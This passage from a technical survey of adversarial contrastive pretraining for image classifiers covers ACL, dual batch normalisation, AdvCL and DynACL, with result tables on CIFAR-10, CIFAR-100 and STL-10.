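Dual stream (DS) uses four views of each image: the clean pair $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j)$ and the perturbed pair $(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i, \tilde{x}_j+\delta_j)$. It adds SimCLR's loss on the clean pair to A2A's loss on the perturbed pair. In later papers, "ACL" without a named variant usually refers to DS.

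### The dual-stream algorithm

Each training step augments every image in the batch twice and then searches for both perturbations together:

$$\delta_i,\delta_j = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}\big(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\;\tilde{x}_j+\delta_j;\;\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}^{\mathrm{adv}}\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{NT}}$ is the NT-Xent loss, $\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ stands for the normalisation parameters reserved for adversarial images, and $\theta$ for all the other weights of the encoder and projector. The algorithm then computes the total loss,

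$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}\big(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{NT}}\big(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\tilde{x}_j+\delta_j;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}^{\mathrm{adv}}\big),$$

and updates $\theta$ and both sets of normalisation parameters to reduce it. By default $\alpha = 1$, so the two pairs count equally.

No term in this loss compares a clean view with a perturbed one, so the two streams affect each other only through the shared weights $\theta$, which have to produce good features for both. RoCL, by contrast, directly pulls together the features of an image and its perturbed version.

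Jiang and colleagues ran five PGD steps per batch, fewer than in fine-tuning, to speed up pretraining. They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs with batches of 512 images. They weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally, which is closer to a 2015 recipe by Goodfellow and colleagues that mixes clean and perturbed images than to Mądry's training, which uses only perturbed images. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the weighting as in line with Mądry's objective. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, had compared these two recipes for supervised training, and their results led to ACL's unusual use of separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images.

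### What batch normalisation computes

A ResNet-18 contains a batch normalisation (BN) layer after each convolution. The convolution produces a stack of feature maps called channels, and the BN layer rescales each channel separately. For a value $x$ in a given channel, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta .$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. The layer also keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ and uses them at test time, so that the output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

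BN can cause problems when a batch mixes two populations with different statistics. Suppose that in some channel the clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the adversarial images have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An even mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.66. After normalisation, the clean images have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the adversarial images have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. Neither group has the usual zero mean and unit standard deviation, and the next layer receives them on different scales. Both groups must also share a single $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

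Dual batch normalisation gives each BN layer two sets of $\mu$, $\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The network normalises clean images with one set and adversarial images with the other, but uses the same convolutions for both. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 normalised channels, so a second set of scales and offsets adds only 9,600 trainable weights to about eleven million.

ACL took separate normalisation from AdvProp. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp to raise clean accuracy in supervised training, and the method raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Because its goal is clean accuracy, AdvProp discards the adversarial BN layers after training. ACL is designed for robustness, so it normally keeps them for fine-tuning and testing.

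### Results after full fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues compared the variants under AFF on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD as the attack.

| Pretraining | BN during pretraining | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | Single | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| A2A | Single | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| A2S | Single | 75.15 | 35.60 |
| A2S | Dual | 80.82 | 52.11 |
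| Dual stream | Single | 73.15 | 40.10 |
| Dual stream | Dual | 82.19 | 52.82 |

A2A barely improves robust accuracy over SimCLR, and its clean accuracy is lower than with no pretraining. The dual stream, which adds the clean pair to A2A with its own BN layers, improves on A2A by 2.70 points in robust accuracy and 3.51 in clean accuracy. It also has higher clean accuracy than SimCLR. Its lead over A2S is smaller, at 0.71 points in robust accuracy and 1.37 in clean accuracy, and A2S requires attacking only one view per image.

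The choice of normalisation matters far more than the choice of variant. With a single set of BN layers, the dual stream loses 12.72 points of robust accuracy and ends well below a network with no pretraining. Full fine-tuning with 50,000 labels does not recover the lost accuracy. A2A avoids the problem because every image it trains on is adversarial.

ACL also helped on other tests. On CIFAR-100, the dual stream reached 56.77% clean and 28.33% robust accuracy, compared with 49.12% and 23.07% from random weights. On a larger network, Wide-ResNet-34-10, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.79 points in clean accuracy and 1.26 in robust accuracy. Across 19 attacks and corruptions absent from training, ACL's accuracy was on average 2.42 points higher than the Selfie encoder's, though slightly lower on Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning was also much faster. An ACL encoder reached 47.38% robust accuracy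 after one epoch, and a network with random weights needed 74 more epochs to match it.

ACL's gain under AFF looks more modest next to a supervised baseline in the supplement. AugMix, which mixes several augmented versions of an image and penalises inconsistent predictions, scored 81.73% clean and 52.38% robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. ACL beat it by less than half a percentage point on each measure. When all the labels are available, adding a consistency penalty like AugMix's to supervised training gives most of the improvement that ACL gets from 1,000 epochs of pretraining.

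### One encoder with two sets of normalisation parameters

AFF changes the whole network, so it cannot show what each set of BN layers contributes. Jiang and colleagues therefore froze a dual-stream encoder and trained only a linear classifier, once on features from the clean branch and once on those from the adversarial branch.

| Branch | SLF clean | SLF robust | ALF clean | ALF robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
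| Clean BN | 91.02 | 0.20 | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial BN | 79.76 | 30.31 | 74.22 | 44.22 |

The network behaves like an ordinary SimCLR encoder when it uses its clean branch, and has almost no resistance to attack. Training the classifier on adversarial images does not help, so the weakness lies in the features. The same convolutions produce features that resist attack when the network uses its adversarial branch, but clean accuracy is about 11 points lower. The shared weights therefore do not make the encoder robust without the adversarial branch's small set of normalisation parameters.

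Anyone who uses an ACL encoder without fine-tuning it must therefore load the right branch. The choice hardly matters under AFF, where starting from the clean branch gave 82.46% clean and 52.36% robust accuracy, and starting from the adversarial branch gave 82.19% and 52.82%. Labelled adversarial training evidently adjusts the normalisation parameters quickly, which is another reason to distrust AFF as a measure of pretraining.

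ACL's robust accuracy with a frozen encoder is lower than RoCL's, but the two papers used different testing procedures. Luo and colleagues later tested an ACL encoder with PGD under SLF and got a result ten points above the original figure, so how the linear classifier is trained or which attack settings are used must make a large difference.

### Training with few labels

ACL's gains with few labels come from a three-stage procedure. Jiang and colleagues first pretrain the encoder on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without labels. They then fine-tune it non-adversarially on the few labelled images and use the resulting classifier to assign pseudo-labels to the whole training set. Finally, they return to the pretrained encoder and train it adversarially on all the images. The loss in this stage combines cross-entropy on the true labels, a term that pulls the network's predictions towards the earlier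 classifier's, and a penalty for predicting differently on clean and adversarial versions of an image.

The baseline, UAT++, also combines pseudo-labels with this kind of penalty but uses no pretraining. The table gives clean and robust accuracy as percentages.

| Labels available | UAT++ | Selfie pretraining | ACL pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79 / 50.43 | 72.16 / 50.37 | 76.66 / 51.09 |
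| 1% | 41.88 / 30.46 | 53.54 / 37.75 | 75.66 / 50.67 |

With 5,000 labels, ACL pretraining mostly improves clean accuracy. When only 500 labels are available, the UAT++ baseline collapses, but the version pretrained with ACL loses one point of clean accuracy and less than half a point of robust accuracy compared with its 5,000-label results.

Pseudo-label accuracy explains most of this difference. With 1% of the labels, the classifier built on ACL labelled 86.73% of the training images correctly, compared with 46.75% with Selfie and 37.67% without pretraining. The UAT++ baseline therefore trained adversarially on a set in which more than three in five labels were wrong.

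Good pseudo-labels require high clean accuracy, which a SimCLR encoder already provides. The comparison does not include one, so we cannot tell how much of the gain depends on adversarial pretraining. It might take less compute to produce the labels with SimCLR and train for robustness only in the last stage.

### Do clean and adversarial images form two domains?

Jiang and colleagues justify dual BN by arguing that clean and adversarial images have different feature statistics. The idea comes from Xie and Yuille, who proposed that the two kinds of image belong to different domains, as photographs and drawings do. If so, a BN layer that averages over both would estimate statistics that are wrong for each.

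Xie and Yuille's main evidence comes from supervised training of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They tested the network with a 2,000-step targeted attack, which tries to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, and adding clean images reduced this to 20.9%. Using separate BN layers for the two kinds of image raised it to 38.3%. The clean branch also matched the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images, at about 79%. They also plotted the running means and variances of 20 channels. These differed markedly between the two branches and tended to be larger in the adversarial branch.

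Other work supports the idea that attacks shift the statistics. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) finds that when a network's stored BN statistics come from clean images, its accuracy under attack rises if the BN layers use the attacked batch's statistics instead. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows different channel statistics for two ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones. This comparison is weak evidence that clean and adversarial images form two domains, because the networks have different weights and would probably produce different statistics even on identical images.

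However, dual BN changes more than the statistics. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that domain-specific normalisation combines separate decisions about the statistics used in training, the statistics used in testing, and the learned scale and offset. Xie and Yuille's experiment changed all three at once, as did Jiang and colleagues' test of the frozen encoder, which they interpreted as confirmation that the two branches capture distinct statistics.

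Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested whether dual BN works because it separates the batch statistics or because it separates the scales and offsets. They trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with shared batch statistics but separate scales and offsets. It matched the robust accuracy of full dual BN, above 34%, whereas a network that shared everything lost nearly all its robustness. Networks with layer normalisation or group normalisation, which compute their statistics from each image alone and so cannot mix the two populations, also lost their robustness when they shared scales and offsets. They regained it when each kind of image had its own, which suggests that mixed statistics were not the cause.

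This contradicts Xie and Yuille's earlier finding that group normalisation worked about as well as dual BN. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of an untargeted attack, which is harder to resist because it succeeds if the network makes any mistake.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to CIFAR-10, with supervised training of a ResNet-18 on both clean and adversarial images. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, using the adversarial branch wherever the network has two.

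| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |
| Scale and offset only | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Both | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |

At 16/255, separate scales and offsets give the full benefit of dual BN, while separate statistics alone give less than half of it. At 8/255, the usual limit for robust pretraining, either change alone gives nearly the full benefit. The results at 8/255 therefore don't justify Zhang and colleagues' claim to have thoroughly refuted the earlier claims about statistics. The first row also shows that a weak test can be misleading. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the fully shared network scored 49.75%, only 1.58 points below dual BN.

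Their objection to Xie and Yuille's plot is more convincing. The clean and adversarial branches have different scales and offsets, which change the values that reach every later BN layer. The plotted difference therefore reflects the branch as well as the images. When Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through the same branch, the statistics almost coincided, even in the clean branch, where the attack succeeds nearly every time. In a network trained only on clean images, random noise of size 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of the same size. Accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and 0% under the attack, so a shift in means and variances cannot be what makes adversarial images so damaging.

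In an experiment relevant to ACL's frozen encoder, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversarial branch's scales and offsets but recomputed its statistics from clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, going from 46.19% to 46.55%. With the clean branch's scales and offsets, robust accuracy was zero whether the statistics came from clean or adversarial images. The drop from 30.31% to 0.20% in Jiang and colleagues' test looks like the same effect, which would make the learned scales and offsets its probable cause. The statistics still have to fit the branch, since copying the clean branch's stored statistics into the adversarial branch cut accuracy under AutoAttack to 9.16%.

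Zhang and colleagues propose that the network faces two tasks rather than two domains. Accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack require different features, so the network needs some separate weights for each. These weights don't have to be in the normalisation layers. A ResNet-18 with one set of BN layers but two linear classifiers reached 16.50% under AutoAttack at 16/255, and Rebuffi and colleagues got good results from a vision transformer by duplicating a single input vector of 768 numbers. Reducing the conflict between the tasks also helps. When Zhang and colleagues added a TRADES-like penalty for predicting differently on clean and adversarial images, the accuracy of a fully shared network rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above dual BN.

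A2S fits this last result less well. Its loss already pulls a perturbed view towards a clean one, yet with a single set of BN layers it did even worse than the dual stream. The evidence against the two-domain account comes from networks trained with labels, and contrastive features may behave differently from class predictions. *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) found that, in self-supervised adversarial training, mixing clean and adversarial images in one batch gave higher robust accuracy than separating them (41.4% against 35.5%). But the mixed batches also contained labelled images from another dataset, and the paper attributes part of the gain to these images.

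The two-domain explanation remains in use. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) still attributes the harm to mixed distributions and separates the BN layers during supervised training, but it needs only the adversarial set afterwards. That avoids having to choose between the two sets at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been tampered with. ACL's users have to commit to one branch in advance, and choosing the robust one means giving up the 91% clean accuracy of the other. This problem does not arise when the domains are separate datasets. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) train one network on handwritten digits, clothing and natural photographs with a set of BN layers for each dataset, and the user specifies which dataset an image comes from. At least one method after ACL, *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues,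 2025), removes dual BN and also changes the adversarial loss.

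## Extra views and cluster labels: AdvCL

RoCL and ACL train an encoder to tell individual images apart, but the finished classifier must sort images into classes. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that an encoder can lose much of its robustness when it moves from one task to the other. The paper's method, AdvCL, adds more views of each image and a second training task based on pseudo-labels from clustering.

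### Robustness lost between tasks

Fan and colleagues write the problem as two separate optimisations. The first trains the encoder $f_\theta$ without labels, and the second trains a linear classifier $\phi$ on top of it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{pre}}(x+\delta,\,x;\,\theta), \qquad \min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x)),\,y\big).$$

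The second optimisation is SLF, so all the robustness has to come from pretraining. During pretraining the attacker tries to make one photograph look like another, whereas at test time the attacker tries to change the predicted class. The encoder may therefore learn to stabilise the features that identify individual photographs, while the classifier relies on other features that are still easy to disturb.

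The gap between SLF and ALF roughly measures the loss. In Fan and colleagues' PGD tests on CIFAR-10, a RoCL encoder scored 39.54% under SLF, which trains the classifier on clean images, and 43.11% under ALF, which trains it on adversarial images. ACL scored 42.87% and 45.40%. AFF can repair an encoder that does badly under SLF, but each epoch took 24 times as long.

### Four views and one loss

RoCL and ACL run PGD on augmented views. A random crop may cover as little as a fifth of the picture, yet the eventual attacker will perturb whole images. AdvCL therefore leaves the two augmented views $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$ clean and attacks the original image $x$. Five PGD steps look for

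$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\tau_1(x),\,\tau_2(x),\,x+\delta\big),$$

so the perturbed image moves away from both augmented views and towards other images in the batch. The fourth view, $x_{\mathrm h}$, keeps only the fine detail of $x$.

SimCLR's loss handles two views, so AdvCL uses a multi-view version that Khosla and colleagues had introduced for contrastive learning with labels. For $m$ views of an image, it is

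$$\ell_{\mathrm{CL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)} .$$

$P(i)$ contains the other $m-1$ views of the same image. $N(i)$ contains every view in the batch except $i$, so it includes the positives. With four views and batches of 512 images, each view has three positives and 2,044 negatives, and each image contributes twelve terms to the loss. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5.

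AdvCL's multi-view loss gives each positive its own logarithm, whereas RoCL adds its positives together inside one. A poor adversarial match therefore raises AdvCL's loss more than RoCL's when the clean match is good. In the worked example for RoCL, raising the adversarial positive's similarity from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered the main loss by only 0.09. The same change lowers the anchor's share of the multi-view loss by 0.42.

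In *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider AdvCL closer to RoCL than to ACL because it has no separate clean and adversarial streams. AdvCL's loss compares clean and perturbed views directly.

### The high-frequency view

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. For each colour channel of a 32-by-32 CIFAR image, it gives a 32-by-32 grid of coefficients $q$. The centre $c$ of the grid holds the channel's average brightness, and coefficients further out describe finer patterns. AdvCL sets the middle of the grid to zero and transforms the rest back into an image:

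$$q_{\mathrm h}(i,j)=\begin{cases} q(i,j) & \text{if } d\big((i,j),c\big)\ge r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad x_{\mathrm h}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(q_{\mathrm h}), \qquad r=8 .$$

A coefficient at distance 8 from the centre describes a wave that repeats eight times across the image, or once every four pixels. The filter removes all broader patterns and the average colour, leaving edges and fine texture. It deletes about 200 of the 1,024 coefficients, but these account for most of the contrast in an ordinary photograph. Every experiment uses the same radius, so on images twice as wide the cut-off is a wave that repeats every eight pixels.

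Fan and colleagues give two reasons for adding this view. First, in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks pick up fine, high-frequency detail that people can barely see, and they connect this with how well the networks generalise. Second, attackers tend to concentrate their changes in the same high frequencies. These reasons conflict, because if attackers exploit fine detail, an encoder that learns to recognise images by it could become easier to fool. The case for adding the view therefore rests on the ablations.

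### Pseudo-labels from clustering

AdvCL's second addition gives the encoder a classification task during pretraining, so that it meets something like the later task early. It uses ClusterFit, an existing method for producing pseudo-labels:

1. A separate network, trained beforehand, turns every unlabelled training image into a feature vector. In the main experiments this network is a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet.
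2. The k-means algorithm sorts the normalised vectors into $K$ clusters. It repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors.
3. The number of an image's cluster becomes its pseudo-label $c$.
4. During pretraining, a linear classifier on the AdvCL encoder learns to predict $c$ from adversarial images.

The first three steps happen once, before pretraining starts. The fourth is ordinary supervised adversarial training with cluster numbers in place of class labels. It adds a second term to the objective:

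$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_{\mathrm h}\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\max_{\|\delta_{\mathrm{ce}}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\mathrm{ce}})),\,c\big),$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. Someone with unlabelled images may not know how many classes they contain. AdvCL therefore clusters them five times, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups, gives each clustering its own linear classifier and averages the five losses.

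The objective contains two attacks. The perturbation $\delta$ makes an image hard to distinguish from other images, and $\delta_{\mathrm{ce}}$ pushes it into the wrong cluster. Fan and colleagues extend ACL's dual batch normalisation to three sets of parameters, one for each kind of adversarial image and one shared by the two augmented views and the high-frequency view. They call this TriBN.

The grouping does not fully fit the idea that images with different statistics need separate normalisation. A picture without its average colour and broad shapes differs far more from an ordinary photograph than an image perturbed by 8/255 does, yet it shares a normalisation set with clean images. Fan and colleagues vary the views and pseudo-labels in their ablations but not the number of normalisation sets, so the benefit of the third set is unknown.

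### Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10

Fan and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs and compared it with RoCL, ACL and an encoder from supervised adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PGD used 20 steps, and both attacks limited perturbations to 8/255.

| Pretraining | Test | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean |
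|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | SLF | 42.22 | 44.40 | 79.77 | 19.53 | 23.41 | 50.53 |
| RoCL | SLF | 28.38 | 39.54 | 79.90 | 8.66 | 18.79 | 49.53 |
| ACL | SLF | 39.13 | 42.87 | 77.88 | 16.33 | 20.97 | 47.51 |
| AdvCL | SLF | 42.57 | 50.45 | 80.85 | 19.78 | 27.67 | 48.34 |
| Supervised | AFF | 46.19 | 49.89 | 79.86 | 21.61 | 25.86 | 52.22 |
| RoCL | AFF | 47.88 | 51.35 | 81.01 | 22.38 | 27.49 | 55.10 |
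| ACL | AFF | 49.27 | 52.82 | 82.19 | 23.63 | 29.38 | 56.61 |
| AdvCL | AFF | 49.77 | 52.77 | 83.62 | 24.72 | 28.73 | 56.77 |

With SLF on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's robust accuracy is 7.58 points higher than ACL's under PGD and 3.44 points higher under AutoAttack. For nearly 8% of test images, PGD fails to fool AdvCL but AutoAttack succeeds, about twice the share for ACL. Fan and colleagues checked for misleading gradients by raising the number of PGD steps and the perturbation limit. AdvCL stayed ahead of the other methods, but the check did not show how many vulnerable images PGD was missing.

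Under SLF, AdvCL also scores 0.35 points higher than supervised adversarial training against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. However, SLF handicaps the supervised encoder too, because it discards the robust classifier that the encoder trained with. Under AFF, the supervised baseline reaches 46.19%, well above AdvCL's SLF score of 42.57%. DynACL, which uses no outside images, passed that AdvCL score in 2023 with 45.04%.

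After full fine-tuning, AdvCL is more accurate than ACL against AutoAttack by half a point on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100. It is slightly less accurate against PGD on both datasets. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.43 points higher than ACL's.

There is better evidence that AdvCL reduces the robustness lost between tasks. Its PGD accuracy rises by only 1.56 points when ALF replaces SLF, compared with 2.53 for ACL and 3.57 for RoCL. In Luo and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack, ALF brings AdvCL no gain (42.54% against 42.57%), while ACL gains 3.29 points. A classifier trained on clean images therefore already uses the robustness of AdvCL's encoder. But pseudo-labels may not be the reason, since DynACL doesn't use them and gains only 0.68 points from ALF.

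STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with few labels, in ten classes that mostly match CIFAR-10's. Fan and colleagues used it to test transfer by pretraining on CIFAR images and fine-tuning on STL-10.

| Pretraining | Test | From CIFAR-10: AA | PGD | Clean | From CIFAR-100: AA | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | SLF | 22.26 | 30.45 | 54.70 | 19.54 | 23.63 | 51.11 |
| ACL | SLF | 25.29 | 31.80 | 55.81 | 21.75 | 26.32 | 45.91 |
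| AdvCL | SLF | 25.74 | 35.80 | 63.73 | 20.86 | 30.35 | 50.71 |
| Supervised | AFF | 33.10 | 36.70 | 62.78 | 29.18 | 32.43 | 55.85 |
| ACL | AFF | 32.50 | 35.93 | 62.65 | 28.68 | 32.41 | 57.16 |
| AdvCL | AFF | 34.70 | 37.78 | 63.52 | 30.51 | 33.70 | 61.56 |

In one of these comparisons, transfer from CIFAR-100 under SLF, the ranking depends on the attack. AdvCL is four points ahead of ACL against PGD but 0.89 points behind against AutoAttack. AdvCL's gains in clean accuracy are larger and more consistent, reaching almost eight points in transfer from CIFAR-10.

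### What each addition contributes

Fan and colleagues varied the set of views and measured SLF accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The last row is the full method, which includes pseudo-labels. The other rows presumably include them too.

| Views | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| One augmented view perturbed, the other clean | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Both augmented views perturbed | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Both augmented views, perturbed and clean | 74.22 | 43.51 |
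| Original image perturbed, two clean augmented views | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, plus low-frequency view | 79.83 | 49.51 |
| The same, plus low- and high-frequency views | 80.14 | 50.03 |
| The same, plus high-frequency view (AdvCL) | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Attacking the original image instead of its augmented views brings nearly all the improvement, raising robust accuracy by 6.68 points over the best of the first three rows. The high-frequency view, which features prominently in the paper's abstract, adds 0.26 points of robust accuracy and 0.68 of clean accuracy. Each setting has only one reported figure, so differences this small could be due to chance. The robust accuracy figures all come from PGD, which overstates AdvCL's robustness, so the gain from attacking the original image may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

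A second set of runs varied the pseudo-labels. "All five" refers to the combination of 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters.

| Network that supplies the clusters | Clusters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.73 | 48.89 |
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.34 | 50.10 |
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.52 | 49.21 |
| SimCLR, trained on ImageNet | 10 | 79.93 | 50.12 |
| SimCLR, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 79.07 | 49.16 |
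| SimCLR, trained on ImageNet | All five | 80.85 | 50.45 |
| Supervised, trained on ImageNet | 10 | 78.27 | 50.16 |
| Supervised, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 78.08 | 49.27 |

Pseudo-labels raise clean accuracy by up to 3.12 points and robust accuracy by up to 1.56 points. The clusters don't have to match the real classes closely. With two clusters for ten classes, robust accuracy was 50.09%, almost the same as with ten clusters. With 500 clusters, most of the robustness gain disappeared.

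*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* independently compares AdvCL with a simpler version that keeps the attack on the original image but omits the high-frequency view and the pseudo-labels. The simpler version scored 78.90% on clean images and 50.27% under PGD, while full AdvCL scored 81.35% and 51.00%. Together, the two additions raised robust accuracy by 0.73 points and nearly doubled the time per epoch. Both encoders were trained for 400 epochs because AdvCL overfitted severely at the 1,000 epochs of the original recipe.

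### Is AdvCL label-free?

AdvCL's main results use no class labels before fine-tuning. The network that supplies the clusters was trained with SimCLR, which needs only images. Luo and colleagues confirm in their appendix that this network is based on SimCLR, although they refer at one point to AdvCL's "ImageNet labels". Only the ablation uses a network trained with ImageNet's class labels. That network changes robust accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point and lowers clean accuracy by one to two points, compared with the SimCLR network at the same number of clusters.

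AdvCL uses outside data from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, roughly 25 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. People selected these photographs to fill named categories. RoCL and ACL did not use such data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published training times leave out the time spent pretraining on ImageNet.

This extra data seems to contribute very little in Fan and colleagues' runs. With ten clusters, replacing the CIFAR-10 network with the ImageNet one raises robust accuracy by 0.02 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.41 points. With 100 clusters, the same change lowers both slightly. They credit AdvCL's best result to ImageNet features that generalise better, but that result also combines five clusterings, and they don't report that combination for the CIFAR-10 network.

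Luo and colleagues got a very different result when they retrained AdvCL with clusters from a network trained only on the target dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

| Source of the clusters | CIFAR-10, SLF | CIFAR-10, ALF | CIFAR-10, AFF | CIFAR-100, SLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | 42.57 / 80.85 | 42.54 / 79.41 | 49.97 / 83.27 | 19.78 / 48.34 |
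| Network trained on the target dataset | 37.46 / 73.23 | 37.28 / 73.15 | 48.58 / 82.31 | 15.45 / 37.58 |

Without ImageNet, AdvCL loses about five points of robust accuracy under SLF on CIFAR-10 and falls just below ACL's 37.62%. The SLF figures in the first row match the original paper's to two decimal places, so Luo and colleagues probably copied them. But the gap is just as large under ALF, for which the original paper has no AutoAttack figures, so a difference in how the two groups tested their encoders cannot easily explain it.

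The missing ImageNet data cannot easily explain all of it either. The retrained encoder's clean accuracy of 73.23% is 4.5 points lower than Fan and colleagues obtained without pseudo-labels, and about seven points lower than they obtained with clusters from CIFAR-10. Something else probably went wrong in the retraining. Overfitting at 1,000 epochs is one possible cause, especially since Fan and colleagues report the best model for each setting and Luo and colleagues report the last. An AutoAttack test of two encoders that differ only in the source of their clusters would show how much that source matters, but neither paper includes one.

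AdvCL can do well without ImageNet on at least one dataset. When Luo and colleagues pretrained it directly on STL-10, using clusters from a network trained on the same dataset, it reached 45.26% under AutoAttack, twelve points above ACL. On Tiny ImageNet, Fan and colleagues report 19.39% under PGD for AdvCL and 17.25% for ACL, but if they used their usual clustering network, it had probably already trained on full-size versions of the same photographs.

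## Changing augmentation and loss weights during training: DynACL and DynACL++

AdvCL gained most of its robustness by attacking whole images instead of cropped and recoloured ones. DynACL (dynamic adversarial contrastive learning), which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the same mismatch between training and test images differently. It keeps ACL's clean and adversarial streams but weakens the augmentation in steps during pretraining, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one. DynACL++ follows this pretraining with a short round of adversarial training on pseudo-labels.

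### Why strong augmentation may hurt robustness

With standard training, contrastive learning nearly matches supervised learning on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues' conference poster gives clean accuracies of 92.58% and 93.02%. With adversarial training, ACL reaches 37.62% under AutoAttack and a supervised network 46.23%, a gap of 8.61 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this larger gap to augmentation. Supervised adversarial training usually just mirrors images and shifts them by a few pixels, whereas ACL uses SimCLR's heavy cropping and colour distortion. Contrastive learning needs these distortions, but they make the training images look unlike the test images.

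Two measurements on CIFAR-10 support this account. For one, Luo and colleagues compared augmented training images with untouched test images using the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are augmented training images, $y$ and $y'$ are test images, and $k$ is high when two images have similar pixel values. If both sets follow the same distribution, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. Contrastive augmentation produced a discrepancy about six times as large as supervised augmentation did. The discrepancy also grew with augmentation strength when similarity was measured using a trained network's features instead of pixel values.

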